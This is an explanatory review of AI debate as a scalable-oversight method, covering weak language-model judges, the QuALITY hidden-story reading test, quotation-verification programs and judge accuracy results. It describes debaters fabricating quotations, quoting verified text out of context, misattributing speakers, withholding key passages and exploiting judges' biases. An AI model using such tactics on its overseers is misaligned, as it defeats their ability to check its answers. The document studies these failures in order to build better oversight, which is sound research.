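# Weak language-model judges and verified evidence in debates between stronger models

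## Background: a debate about a text the judge cannot read

AI debate is a method for a less capable judge to check a more capable AI system's answers. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and the judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much of the experimental work since then has used a reading test in which the debaters can read a long story but the judge cannot. A program marks which of the debaters' quotations appear in the story.

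### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. This depends on raters being able to tell true answers from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

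The supervisor can also be a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may use a model of the previous generation to judge the next one during training. Such supervision is most needed on tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. It is still a research programme, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

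Irving and colleagues distinguish three levels of task difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when they are done well. For the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that. Debate is a zero-sum game in which this exchange of criticism continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge declares a winner.

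In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. One answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need a list of every consideration about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the consideration that matters most.

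A mathematical example shows how debate could help a limited judge settle questions it cannot check alone. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot check the count, so the debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and the opponent names that half. They repeat this until one number remains, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. More generally, a judge restricted to polynomial-time computation (work that grows manageably with the size of the question) can settle any problem in the class NP by checking one proposed answer and its supporting evidence. With a debate of polynomial length and perfect play on both sides, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that theorists believe is much larger.

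Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. The practical case rests on their central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They also require that whatever the debaters reveal from a source too large for the judge be genuine, a condition that shaped the later experiments. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden. In their small experiment, the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit and could not falsify them. The debate raised an image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the classifier saw six pixels.

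The central claim has a mixed record with human judges and ordinary prose. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a known bias in human reasoning. Judges sided with that debater in 119 of the 188 cases they decided on grounds other than inconsistencies in the stories, but in only two of the eight where they looked for inconsistencies. The difference is suggestive, but eight cases are far too few to support a conclusion.

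### The reading test

To test oversight today, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers somebody knows. Bowman and colleagues, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, call this design sandwiching, because the model sits between a non-expert who must rely on it and an expert who checks the result afterwards. A reliable answer key can replace the expert.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 such questions on 381 English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers read a whole text before composing four-option questions about it. Two groups of readers then answered each question, one with unlimited time and the other with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of the total, form a subset called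 HARD. A fresh group of readers with access to the full texts reached 93.5% accuracy by majority vote, and 89.1% on HARD, so the answers can be found in the texts. Picking the option that shares the most words with the text scores 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The first debates on these questions did not help. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the correct option and for a wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three supporting snippets of the text. Crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the passage, either alone, with the snippets, or with both the snippets and the arguments. The snippets made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

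Parrish and colleagues suspected that the trouble was the lack of any reply, since the opposing writers had worked independently. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments and gave better-qualified judges up to five minutes. When judges had only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure, they were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and snippets, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

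In both experiments the judge could consult the passage as well as the arguments. Michael and colleagues instead showed the judge only the debaters' arguments and short excerpts from the passage. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. With skilled human debaters, this design produced the first clear advantage for debate on the task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to language models, and that version has become the usual point of reference.

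Khan and colleagues kept only the science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and filtered the questions on five conditions:

- Every reader with unlimited time chose the correct answer.
- Fewer than half of the hurried readers did.
- All the readers with unlimited time found the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Those readers gave it an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the text it requires, on a scale where 1 means a sentence or two.
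- The question writer's own answer matched the one the readers voted for.

They then cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that readers had named as most tempting. Using a tempting wrong option matters because models trained to be honest tend to concede when told to defend an obvious falsehood, which reveals the answer to the judge. A long story usually contains some passage that seems to support the distractor, so the debater assigned to it has something to cite.

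Using fiction makes it unlikely that the judge already knows the answer. A judge may happen to know a fact about economics or medicine, but hardly anyone knows what a minor character wanted in a magazine story from the 1950s. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Model judges need more care because the stories are in the public domain and probably in training data, so a model may have memorized parts of a text it hasn't been shown.

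### Protocols, baselines and a weak rival

In Khan and colleagues' debates, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers over three rounds. Both write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and each argument is limited to 150 words. In consultancy, a single model argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question this consultant. The consultant gets 300 words a round, so that the judge sees about the same amount of text in both protocols. Two other setups, which involve no arguments, provide the lower and upper baselines.

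| Arrangement | What the judge reads | What comparing it with debate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | The question and the two answers | Whether the debaters convey anything useful |
| Judge with the text | The question, the answers and the whole story | How much the judge still loses by relying on debaters |
| Consultancy | One model's case for its assigned answer | What the opponent contributes |

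The naive judge also serves as a check on memory. If it scores well above 50%, it has either met the story in training or can guess from the wording of the answers. The judge with the text gives a realistic ceiling, since even a model with the whole story makes mistakes. Researchers often combine the two baselines into one number, the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy under the protocol − accuracy of the naive judge) ÷ (accuracy of the judge with the text − accuracy of the naive judge)

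If a naive judge scored 50%, the same judge scored 90% with the text, and the judge of a debate scored 74%, debate would have recovered 24 of the 40 available percentage points, or 60%.

Debate's win over consultancy, which papers on debate often present first, is the least informative of the three comparisons. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert addresses someone who cannot check what it says. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time gives both answers equal odds at the start, as in a debate, but it also limits how accurate a judge can be by trusting the consultant. If the judge accepts the consultant's answer in a share *a* of the cases where it is right and a share *b* of those where it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*) ÷ 2. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores exactly 50%,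 however much the consultant knows. Outside the experiment, the same judge would score 80% by believing a model that answered 80% of such questions correctly and argued for its own answers.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried. They note that consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They also looked for stronger evidence for debate, either a large lead over the naive judge or accuracy matching that of the judge who has the text, and found neither.

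One fairer comparison for debate is open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use these systems, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, someone decides whether to accept a single model's answer. But in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an open consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes.

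Another alternative to debate is double consultancy, in which the judge hears one consultant argue for each answer, but the consultants do not reply to each other. The results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggest that most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from hearing both sides. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder ones, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Letting the two sides reply to each other added 0.3 percentage points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones.

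### Two ways for a judge to be weak

Information asymmetry means the debaters can read the source text and the judge cannot. Capability asymmetry means the debaters are more capable than the judge, whether or not they have more information. People worry about future AI mainly because of capability asymmetry, but the reading test mainly creates information asymmetry.

Khan and colleagues call their judges weak and their debaters strong, which can obscure the difference between lacking information and lacking ability. In their main result for model judges, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, so the judge was weaker only in that it could not read the story. They also tried less able judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were weaker in both respects. They had practical reasons for hiding the story. A judge that could read it might ignore the debaters and work out the answer alone,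 so hiding it made the judge rely on the debate. Hiding the story also let them use the best model available as judge, at a time when lesser models weighed arguments badly.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hidden text. Claude 2 judging debates between GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge exam questions did no better than Claude 2 answering alone. When one model filled every role, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. These models are long superseded, but the problem has not disappeared with newer ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific developments before less able judges, with no source text to withhold. In the simplest version of the test, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat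 less accurate, though the drop was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that in the reading test the debaters look things up for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret the earlier results partly this way, since debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage. Their own judges saw the whole problem, a programming or logic task, and a proposed solution. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

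A gain on the QuALITY stories is therefore evidence that a judge can use facts that rival debaters select for it. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability. Even using selected facts depends on those facts being real. Khan and colleagues warn that a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story if its quotations were not checked, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell.

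## Building the quotation check and measuring what it adds

A judge who cannot read the story needs some assurance that the debaters' quotations are real. The debaters in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment could not alter the pixels they revealed, but a language model can invent a sentence and put quotation marks around it. The experimenters therefore use a short program that searches the story for each quotation and labels the result. The verified quotations make a large difference to the judge's accuracy, though researchers disagree about what that means for debate.

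### How the check works

In the version by Khan and colleagues, each debater receives the story, the question, both answers and the debate so far. It first plans its argument and lists useful quotations in a private scratchpad. It then writes the argument for the judge, putting each quotation between "quote" tags. Its instructions state that a fact checker will examine the quotations, that unverified ones will count against it, and that it will get credit for exposing an opponent's misleading quotations.

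The program then processes the argument:

1. It finds each quotation between quote tags.
2. It converts the quotation and the whole story to lower case and removes the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it replaces the quote tags with v_quote tags, for "verified". If not, it uses u_quote tags, for "unverified".
5. It leaves any quotation without tags as it is.

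The judge reads the argument with the new tags in place. Its instructions explain that verified quotations match the story directly, and that it should not trust unverified quotations or text just because it is in quotation marks. Before answering, it must consider whether the verified quotations give it reason to trust each debater. A judge may not follow these instructions, and some early judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

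From the next round on, the debaters also see the tags, so a debater can point out that its opponent's quotation failed the check. Because it has the story, it can explain why.

The word limit also restricts quoting. Debaters aim for about 100 words per argument, and the judge sees at most 900 words over a whole debate. The stories have a median length of roughly 7,000 tokens. If the program cuts an argument off inside a quotation, it adds a closing tag so that it can still check the remaining fragment.

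### One invented turn

Suppose a story contains this passage:

> The pilot held the hatch. "Last call," she said. Marten set down his bag. "I gave my sister my word," he said, "and she's still at the north dome."

The question is why Marten stays behind. One debater argues, correctly, that he has promised to wait for his sister, and the other argues that he thinks the ship is unsafe. The first debater uses four quotations but leaves one untagged.

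| What the debater quotes | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marten set down his bag | The same string in the story | v_quote |
| I gave my sister my word, and she's still at the north dome. | No match, because the story has "he said" in the middle | u_quote |
| He had flown in her a dozen times and trusted every bolt. | No match, because the debater invented the sentence | u_quote |
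| "Last call", in ordinary quotation marks | Nothing, because the program does not check it | No tag |

The judge then sees the following:

> The pilot gave the "last call", but `<v_quote>`Marten set down his bag`</v_quote>` and explained himself: `<u_quote>`I gave my sister my word, and she's still at the north dome.`</u_quote>` Nor did he fear the ship. `<u_quote>`He had flown in her a dozen times and trusted every bolt.`</u_quote>`

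The middle quotation is the best evidence for the correct answer, and it gives Marten's own words, leaving out only "he said". The last quotation is fabricated, but both have the same tag, so a judge that follows its instructions will rely on neither. It also won't rely on "last call", which is in the story word for word. The only quotation it may rely on describes a man putting down a bag, which fits either answer.

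Real transcripts contain similar cases. Kenton and colleagues show a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. One debater quoted the article with three dots in place of some words, and the program marked the quotation as unverified. The opponent's longer quotation of the same passage has the same words on either side of the gap. Removing punctuation would not have helped, since the words replaced by the dots would still be missing.

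*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier version of the check and gives another example. The question was where Dan took Blote, another character, and the correct answer was a prison. The quotation that pointed most clearly to a prison, which included a barred door and a remark about people doing time, was tagged as unverified (u_quote). Every tagged quotation for the wrong answer was marked as verified (v_quote). A judge that ignored everything unverified would have had little reason to choose the prison.

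A strict check therefore protects the judge from invented quotations but sometimes rejects good evidence. These rejections are less of a problem if debaters copy accurately, and a debater that is shown the failed check can correct its quotation in the next round.

### Three versions of the check

Researchers have built the check in slightly different ways, and some of the differences affect what evidence reaches the judge.

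| Version | Tag the debater writes | Test | Tags the judge sees | Arguments per debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | p_quote | A fairly strict pattern-matching rule | v_quote or u_quote | One |
| Khan and colleagues | quote | Exact match after removing capitals and punctuation | v_quote or u_quote | Three |
| Kenton and colleagues | passage | Search for the passage as a string within the article | v_passage or u_passage | Usually three |

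Radhakrishnan acknowledges that the program marks both harmless copying errors and fabrications as unverified. In that experiment, each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, so neither could correct its own failed quotations or explain its opponent's.

Radhakrishnan also set no limit on how much a debater could quote. A debater could have pasted in the whole story, which would have removed the information asymmetry the test depended on. But the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. If it had risen sharply, Radhakrishnan would have penalised it or imposed stricter limits.

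Kenton and colleagues changed the word "quote" to "passage" because models asked for quotes from a story tended to copy lines of dialogue instead of any text that supported their answer. When the source was an article with no characters, the models often failed to extract anything. This mattered because the experiments also included yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles and a set of very hard science questions. Even in fiction, a line of narration may be the best evidence, and a debater that looks only for dialogue will miss it.

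For the science questions, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debater defending the wrong answer had to find support in a text written to show that it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this made the questions much simpler. A verified quotation is therefore stronger evidence in that task than in one based on a long story, where some passage usually supports a tempting wrong answer.

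The example transcript in a later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also marks verified quotations from a story that the judge cannot read.

### Removing the quotations or the arguments

To find out what the quotations contribute, Khan and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what changes. They compared three conditions:

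- Arguments only: the debaters write prose without the quotation system.
- Quotations only: the debaters present passages from the story with no prose of their own.
- Both: the debaters use quotations within their arguments, as in the main experiments.

They tested each condition in debate and in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo, since superseded, filled every role. The debaters and consultants used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a scoring model scored as most persuasive.

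Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that without quotations, a model defending the wrong answer can lie more easily. With quotations alone, the model defending the correct answer has a strong advantage because the story contains better evidence for its side. Adding arguments gives its opponent a chance to explain that evidence away.

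The prose arguments reduced the judge's accuracy. They may have helped a judge who had never read the story by explaining who the characters are and why a passage matters, but any such benefit was smaller than the harm from misleading explanations. Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read and it is closer to how people use language models. Their main accuracy figures therefore come from a format they knew was not the most accurate for a model judge.

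This result is similar to that of the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where snippets helped the readers and arguments added nothing. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Parrish and colleagues' readers could also consult the passage, but both suggest that the extracts matter more than the arguments.

The ablation's arguments-only condition removes both the quotations and the check, and no condition lets debaters quote without a check. The experiment therefore shows that a judge does better with genuine text than without it, but not how much of the improvement comes from seeing the text and how much from knowing that it is genuine. An unchecked version might have done nearly as well if the models rarely invented quotations, but the check would be essential if they often did.

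### How stronger debaters quote

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with varying amounts of best-of-N sampling and revision, and rated them by their wins and losses. They then counted the quotations that some of these debaters used when arguing against copies of themselves, which gives some idea of how often debaters misquote.

Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, and Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason it was more persuasive than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The Claude models quoted most often, but their quotations were shorter. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and used more quotations that bore little or no resemblance to the story.

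Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers made the debaters stronger. In best-of-N sampling, the program checked the quotations in each candidate argument before the scoring model rated it. The scoring model had the same instruction as the judge not to trust unverified quotations, so it was likely to favour arguments whose quotations had passed. In the revision method, a second model criticised the draft, with instructions to point out unverified quotations and suggest verified ones. As expected, both methods increased the number of verified quotations for every model. The differences between models are harder to explain this way and may reflect how accurately each could copy from a long text.

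To identify outright fabrications, Khan and colleagues looked for quotations of more than seven words that shared no short sequences of words with the story. This measure separates invention from careless copying, which the tags do not. A program could give the judge the same information during the debate, for example by tagging a quotation as a near match and showing the closest passage. The middle quotation in the invented turn above would have received such a tag. Near-match tags would need care, because changing a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it very similar to the original.

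### Whether the check or the arguing does the work

Kenton and colleagues reason from the ablation that if quotations alone produce better verdicts than quotations with arguments, then verification contributes more to the judge's accuracy than argument does. This is a problem for debate because debate is meant to help a judge by having each side expose the flaws in the other's case.

They support this with another result from Khan and colleagues, who tried debates of up to six rounds. Extra rounds did not make the judge more accurate. Accuracy held up with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but fell significantly after the second round with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the best results came after one or two rounds. Opening statements may therefore be enough to answer these questions, and rebuttals may add little. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant change when they cut their debates from three rounds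 to one.

However, the scores that GPT-4-Turbo gave to candidate arguments in Khan and colleagues' study show that persuasion became harder over the rounds for the debater with the wrong answer and easier for the one with the correct answer. Rebuttal may therefore have had some effect without changing many verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the check may have no equivalent in the situation the experiment represents. Someone supervising a system that is better than they are at mathematics or logic may have no program that can verify a debater's statements. Carro and colleagues repeated the concern in 2026, noting that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how well such experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

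The evidence supports a narrower version of the first objection, because the ablation counts only against the debaters' prose. In the quotations-only debates, two opponents still searched a long story for the passages that best supported their own answers, and the program only confirmed that the passages were real. The judge could not have found those passages without the debaters, and a single debater would have had no reason to show the judge both sides.

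*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with double consultancy, and its result points to the same conclusion, since debaters' replies to each other added little once the judge had heard a case for each answer. Both results fit the view that debaters in the reading test mainly look things up for the judge.

Khan and colleagues had already addressed the second objection by limiting their findings to settings in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect any useful form of debate to depend on evidence that someone can check, such as data or quotations from trusted sources. Debaters in mathematics might need simulators, and those in physics could use experimental data. They also acknowledge that a question about science might require evidence from a whole body of published work instead of one short story, and that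 a strong model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite and no tool can easily verify.

These examples differ in how much a successful check would prove. A story determines its own events, so a genuine quotation from it is reliable evidence of what happened. A research paper can be wrong about nature, so confirming that it contains a sentence doesn't show that the sentence is true. Running a simulation or consulting a measurement tests the claim more directly. The quotation check is therefore a better model for disputes about the contents of a document, such as a contract or a long report, than for disputes about what is true.

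Some of the judge's mistakes also have causes other than missing evidence. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates without a source text in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 came from a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and only one of those required verified outside information to settle. A fact-checking tool would therefore have corrected few of these mistakes, though the sample is small and includes only failures.

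A consultancy from the same study shows how a judge may cope when it has nothing to check. The consultant had to argue that a computer program first beat a professional player of the board game Go in 1996. When the judge asked for details, the consultant named a program but never gave the player's name or a source. The judge correctly rejected the claim because of these evasions, but this method might have failed if the consultant had invented a player and a source.

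### What a match leaves open

A match shows only that a sequence of words occurs in the story. The program accepts part of a sentence, so a debater could quote only "he was guilty" from "I never said he was guilty". It also ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn the question "He sold the map?" into the statement "He sold the map." Both quotations would receive a v_quote tag.

Even a complete and accurate quotation may not support the claim attached to it. In one transcript from the human trials by Khan and colleagues, the question was why a character, Conners, is upset with his colleague Bridges. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer, that a senator had reprimanded Conners. It quoted a line in which Conners scolds Bridges for getting a senator's secretary drunk, but the line does not mention a reprimand by the senator. The judge asked for a passage that did, and the consultant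 eventually admitted it was relying on implication. The judge chose the other answer with 85% confidence.

A quotation may also come from the wrong scene. In another debate, the wrong answer was that a boy had taught his friend about isotopes during a hike. The debater defending this answer quoted the boy's explanation, but the boy gave it at dinner, after the hike. The opponent pointed this out and quoted the question from the friend's mother that had prompted it. The judge chose correctly, again with 85% confidence.

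A debater can also attribute a verified quotation to the wrong speaker. In one story, Paul and the narrator explain in turn what they are doing on Earth, but the text does not name the speaker of either line. Paul is researching a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The human judge leaned towards that debater with 55% confidence, partly because the interface had highlighted the whole quotation, which meant only that the words were in the story. In the story's next line, Paul frowns and complains that such tourism could spoil good meat, which would have helped the judge work out who said what. The debater with the correct answer never quoted that line and kept repeating its first quotation.

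Debaters with the correct answer misuse quotations too. In a transcript published by Radhakrishnan, one such debater used the same verified line, in which a character laughs, as evidence of his reaction to two different tricks, though it could not show both.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it, and that requiring each report to be accurate does not control what else the transcript conveys. The ablation is consistent with this, since accuracy fell when debaters could add their own prose to verified quotations.

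A judge also can't tell from a match what a debater has left out. In a consultancy about why nobody in a town knows Haron Gorka, the correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted several townspeople who had never heard of him, but these quotations fitted the correct answer equally well. It omitted a passage about travelling between stars for centuries. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but did not get that passage and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

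In consultancy, where a single consultant addresses a human judge, the most common cause of error was the judge's failure to obtain key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that this contributed to 74% of mistaken verdicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many errors in the earlier experiments with human consultants had a similar cause. When a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

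An opponent in a debate has a reason to produce the missing passage, but has to find it first. Poor choice of quotations by the debater with the correct answer contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistaken verdicts in debates, while unverified quotations from that debater contributed to none.

Some answers are hard to support with any quotation. In one consultancy, the question was how an organisation prevents crime, and the consultant had to show that the organisation did not use brain implants. The consultant could quote the methods that the story lists, but no passage said that implants were not used. When the judge asked twice for evidence that would rule them out, the consultant could only repeat that the story never mentions them. This was true, but the program could not confirm it because it checks only what a debater has quoted. Searching the whole story for the word "implant"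 would have settled the matter. In debates, answers that were difficult to demonstrate with quotations contributed to 26% of mistaken verdicts, and answers that required large inferences beyond the text contributed to 14%.

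## Choosing the judge model and measuring its gain

Once a program checks the quotations, the experimenter has to choose a judge. A more capable model makes better use of the same transcript but is less like the weak supervisor it is meant to represent. The main measurements date from 2024, when Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each compared several judges that are now obsolete. Experiments from 2026 give a better idea of when a weak judge gains from debate, but they do not hide a text from the judge.

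### What GPT-4-Turbo gained

In the main test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself about the QuALITY stories. Its accuracy depended heavily on the information available to it.

| What the judge had | Accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only (naive judge) | 48% | 47, which human judges also answered |
| Consultancy | 54% | The same 47 |
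| Debate | 76% | The same 47 |
| The whole story (judge with the text) | 92.5% | Unspecified |

Khan and colleagues report the 92.5% alongside a more exact debate figure of 75.6%. They tested the judges on both the 47 questions and a larger set of 400, and do not specify which set produced these two figures. The size of the set matters because an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about six percentage points on 47 questions and about two on 400. Debate's 28-point lead over the naive judge is too large to be due to chance, but consultancy's six-point lead could easily be. On the 400 questions, debate again beat both consultancy and the naive judge by a wide margin.

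The naive judge scored 48%, about what guessing would produce, so GPT-4-Turbo had neither memorised the answers nor found clues in their wording. Its improvement must therefore have come from the debaters.

For debate, these figures give a performance gap recovered of:

(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 0.62

Debate thus recovered about 62% of what the judge lost by not reading the story, and consultancy about 13%. Khan and colleagues report 60% for debate, which is also what this calculation gives if the naive judge's 48% is replaced with the 50% expected from guessing.

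This measure is useful for comparing protocols with the same judge, but it can mislead when the judges differ. Suppose a judge that reads poorly scores 50% as a naive judge, 64% with debate and 70% with the text. Debate recovers 70% of its gap, more than it did for GPT-4-Turbo, yet this judge gives the wrong verdict far more often. Choosing a judge therefore requires the accuracies as well as the ratio.

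### Weaker judges reading the same debates

Khan and colleagues also gave the transcripts for the 400 questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 2.1. Debate beat consultancy with every judge. In debate, more capable judges were more accurate and recovered more of the gap, even though all the judges read the same arguments. In consultancy, more capable judges were hardly any more accurate and recovered less of the gap. A capable reader can compare two cases and find the weaker one, but this skill is less useful when there is only one case to read.

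Their tournament results show how much a weak judge misses. The table gives the share of debates that each of three judges, given the same transcripts, awarded to the stronger debater in three lopsided matches. The number after "best of" is how many candidate arguments the model generated for each one it used.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
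| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 2.1 (revised drafts) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (single draft) | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 4, revised) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 2) | 82.9% | 75.7% | 71.0% |

All three judges preferred the same debater in each match, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were closer to chance. Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges were more easily misled by trivial features of an argument and often gave confusing results, especially in small samples. They recommended a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. This made sense for developing a debate protocol in 2024, because a noisy judge makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. But it meant that their best results involved no capability gap between judge and debaters.

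### Nine tasks and four judges

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held beyond one set of stories, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

In three of the nine tasks, a text was hidden from the judge: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a science question. Five tasks had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, formal logic, general exam knowledge, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could take part.

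The next table compares debate with the naive judge, which in tasks without a hidden text is a model answering the question alone.

| Judge | Debate on the three hidden-text tasks | Debate on the five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than the naive judge | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
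| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two protocols were equally good. GPT-3.5's p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is one of several comparisons, any of which might have passed by chance. On the image questions, debate made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges for tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its equals. On these tasks, debate helped one of the two suitable judges slightly and the other not at all. The results for debate are much better when the text is hidden from the judge, but Gemma 7B gained nothing even then. Verified evidence is useful only to a judge that can follow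 an argument about it, so it is worth testing a very small model against its own naive baseline before using it as a judge.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly. If so, the comparison favours the naive judge, and some training in judging might improve the debate judges' performance and change the result.

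On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the text itself. A judge that can read the source should do so, and no result in either study supports replacing that reading with a debate. Debate is an option when the source is too long for the judge or when the judge isn't allowed to see it.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an experiment outside debate, three model judges looked for errors in written answers with and without the source material. Without the source, judges marked 73–80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, compared with 25–57% when they had it. The more capable judges could not make up for the missing source, so a stronger judge is no substitute for evidence. However, nobody in that experiment selected passages for the judge, as debaters do.

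### How the debaters' skill affects the verdict

For debate to remain useful as models improve, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. But judges could also become less accurate, since a more persuasive debater may be better at defending a falsehood. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were correct.

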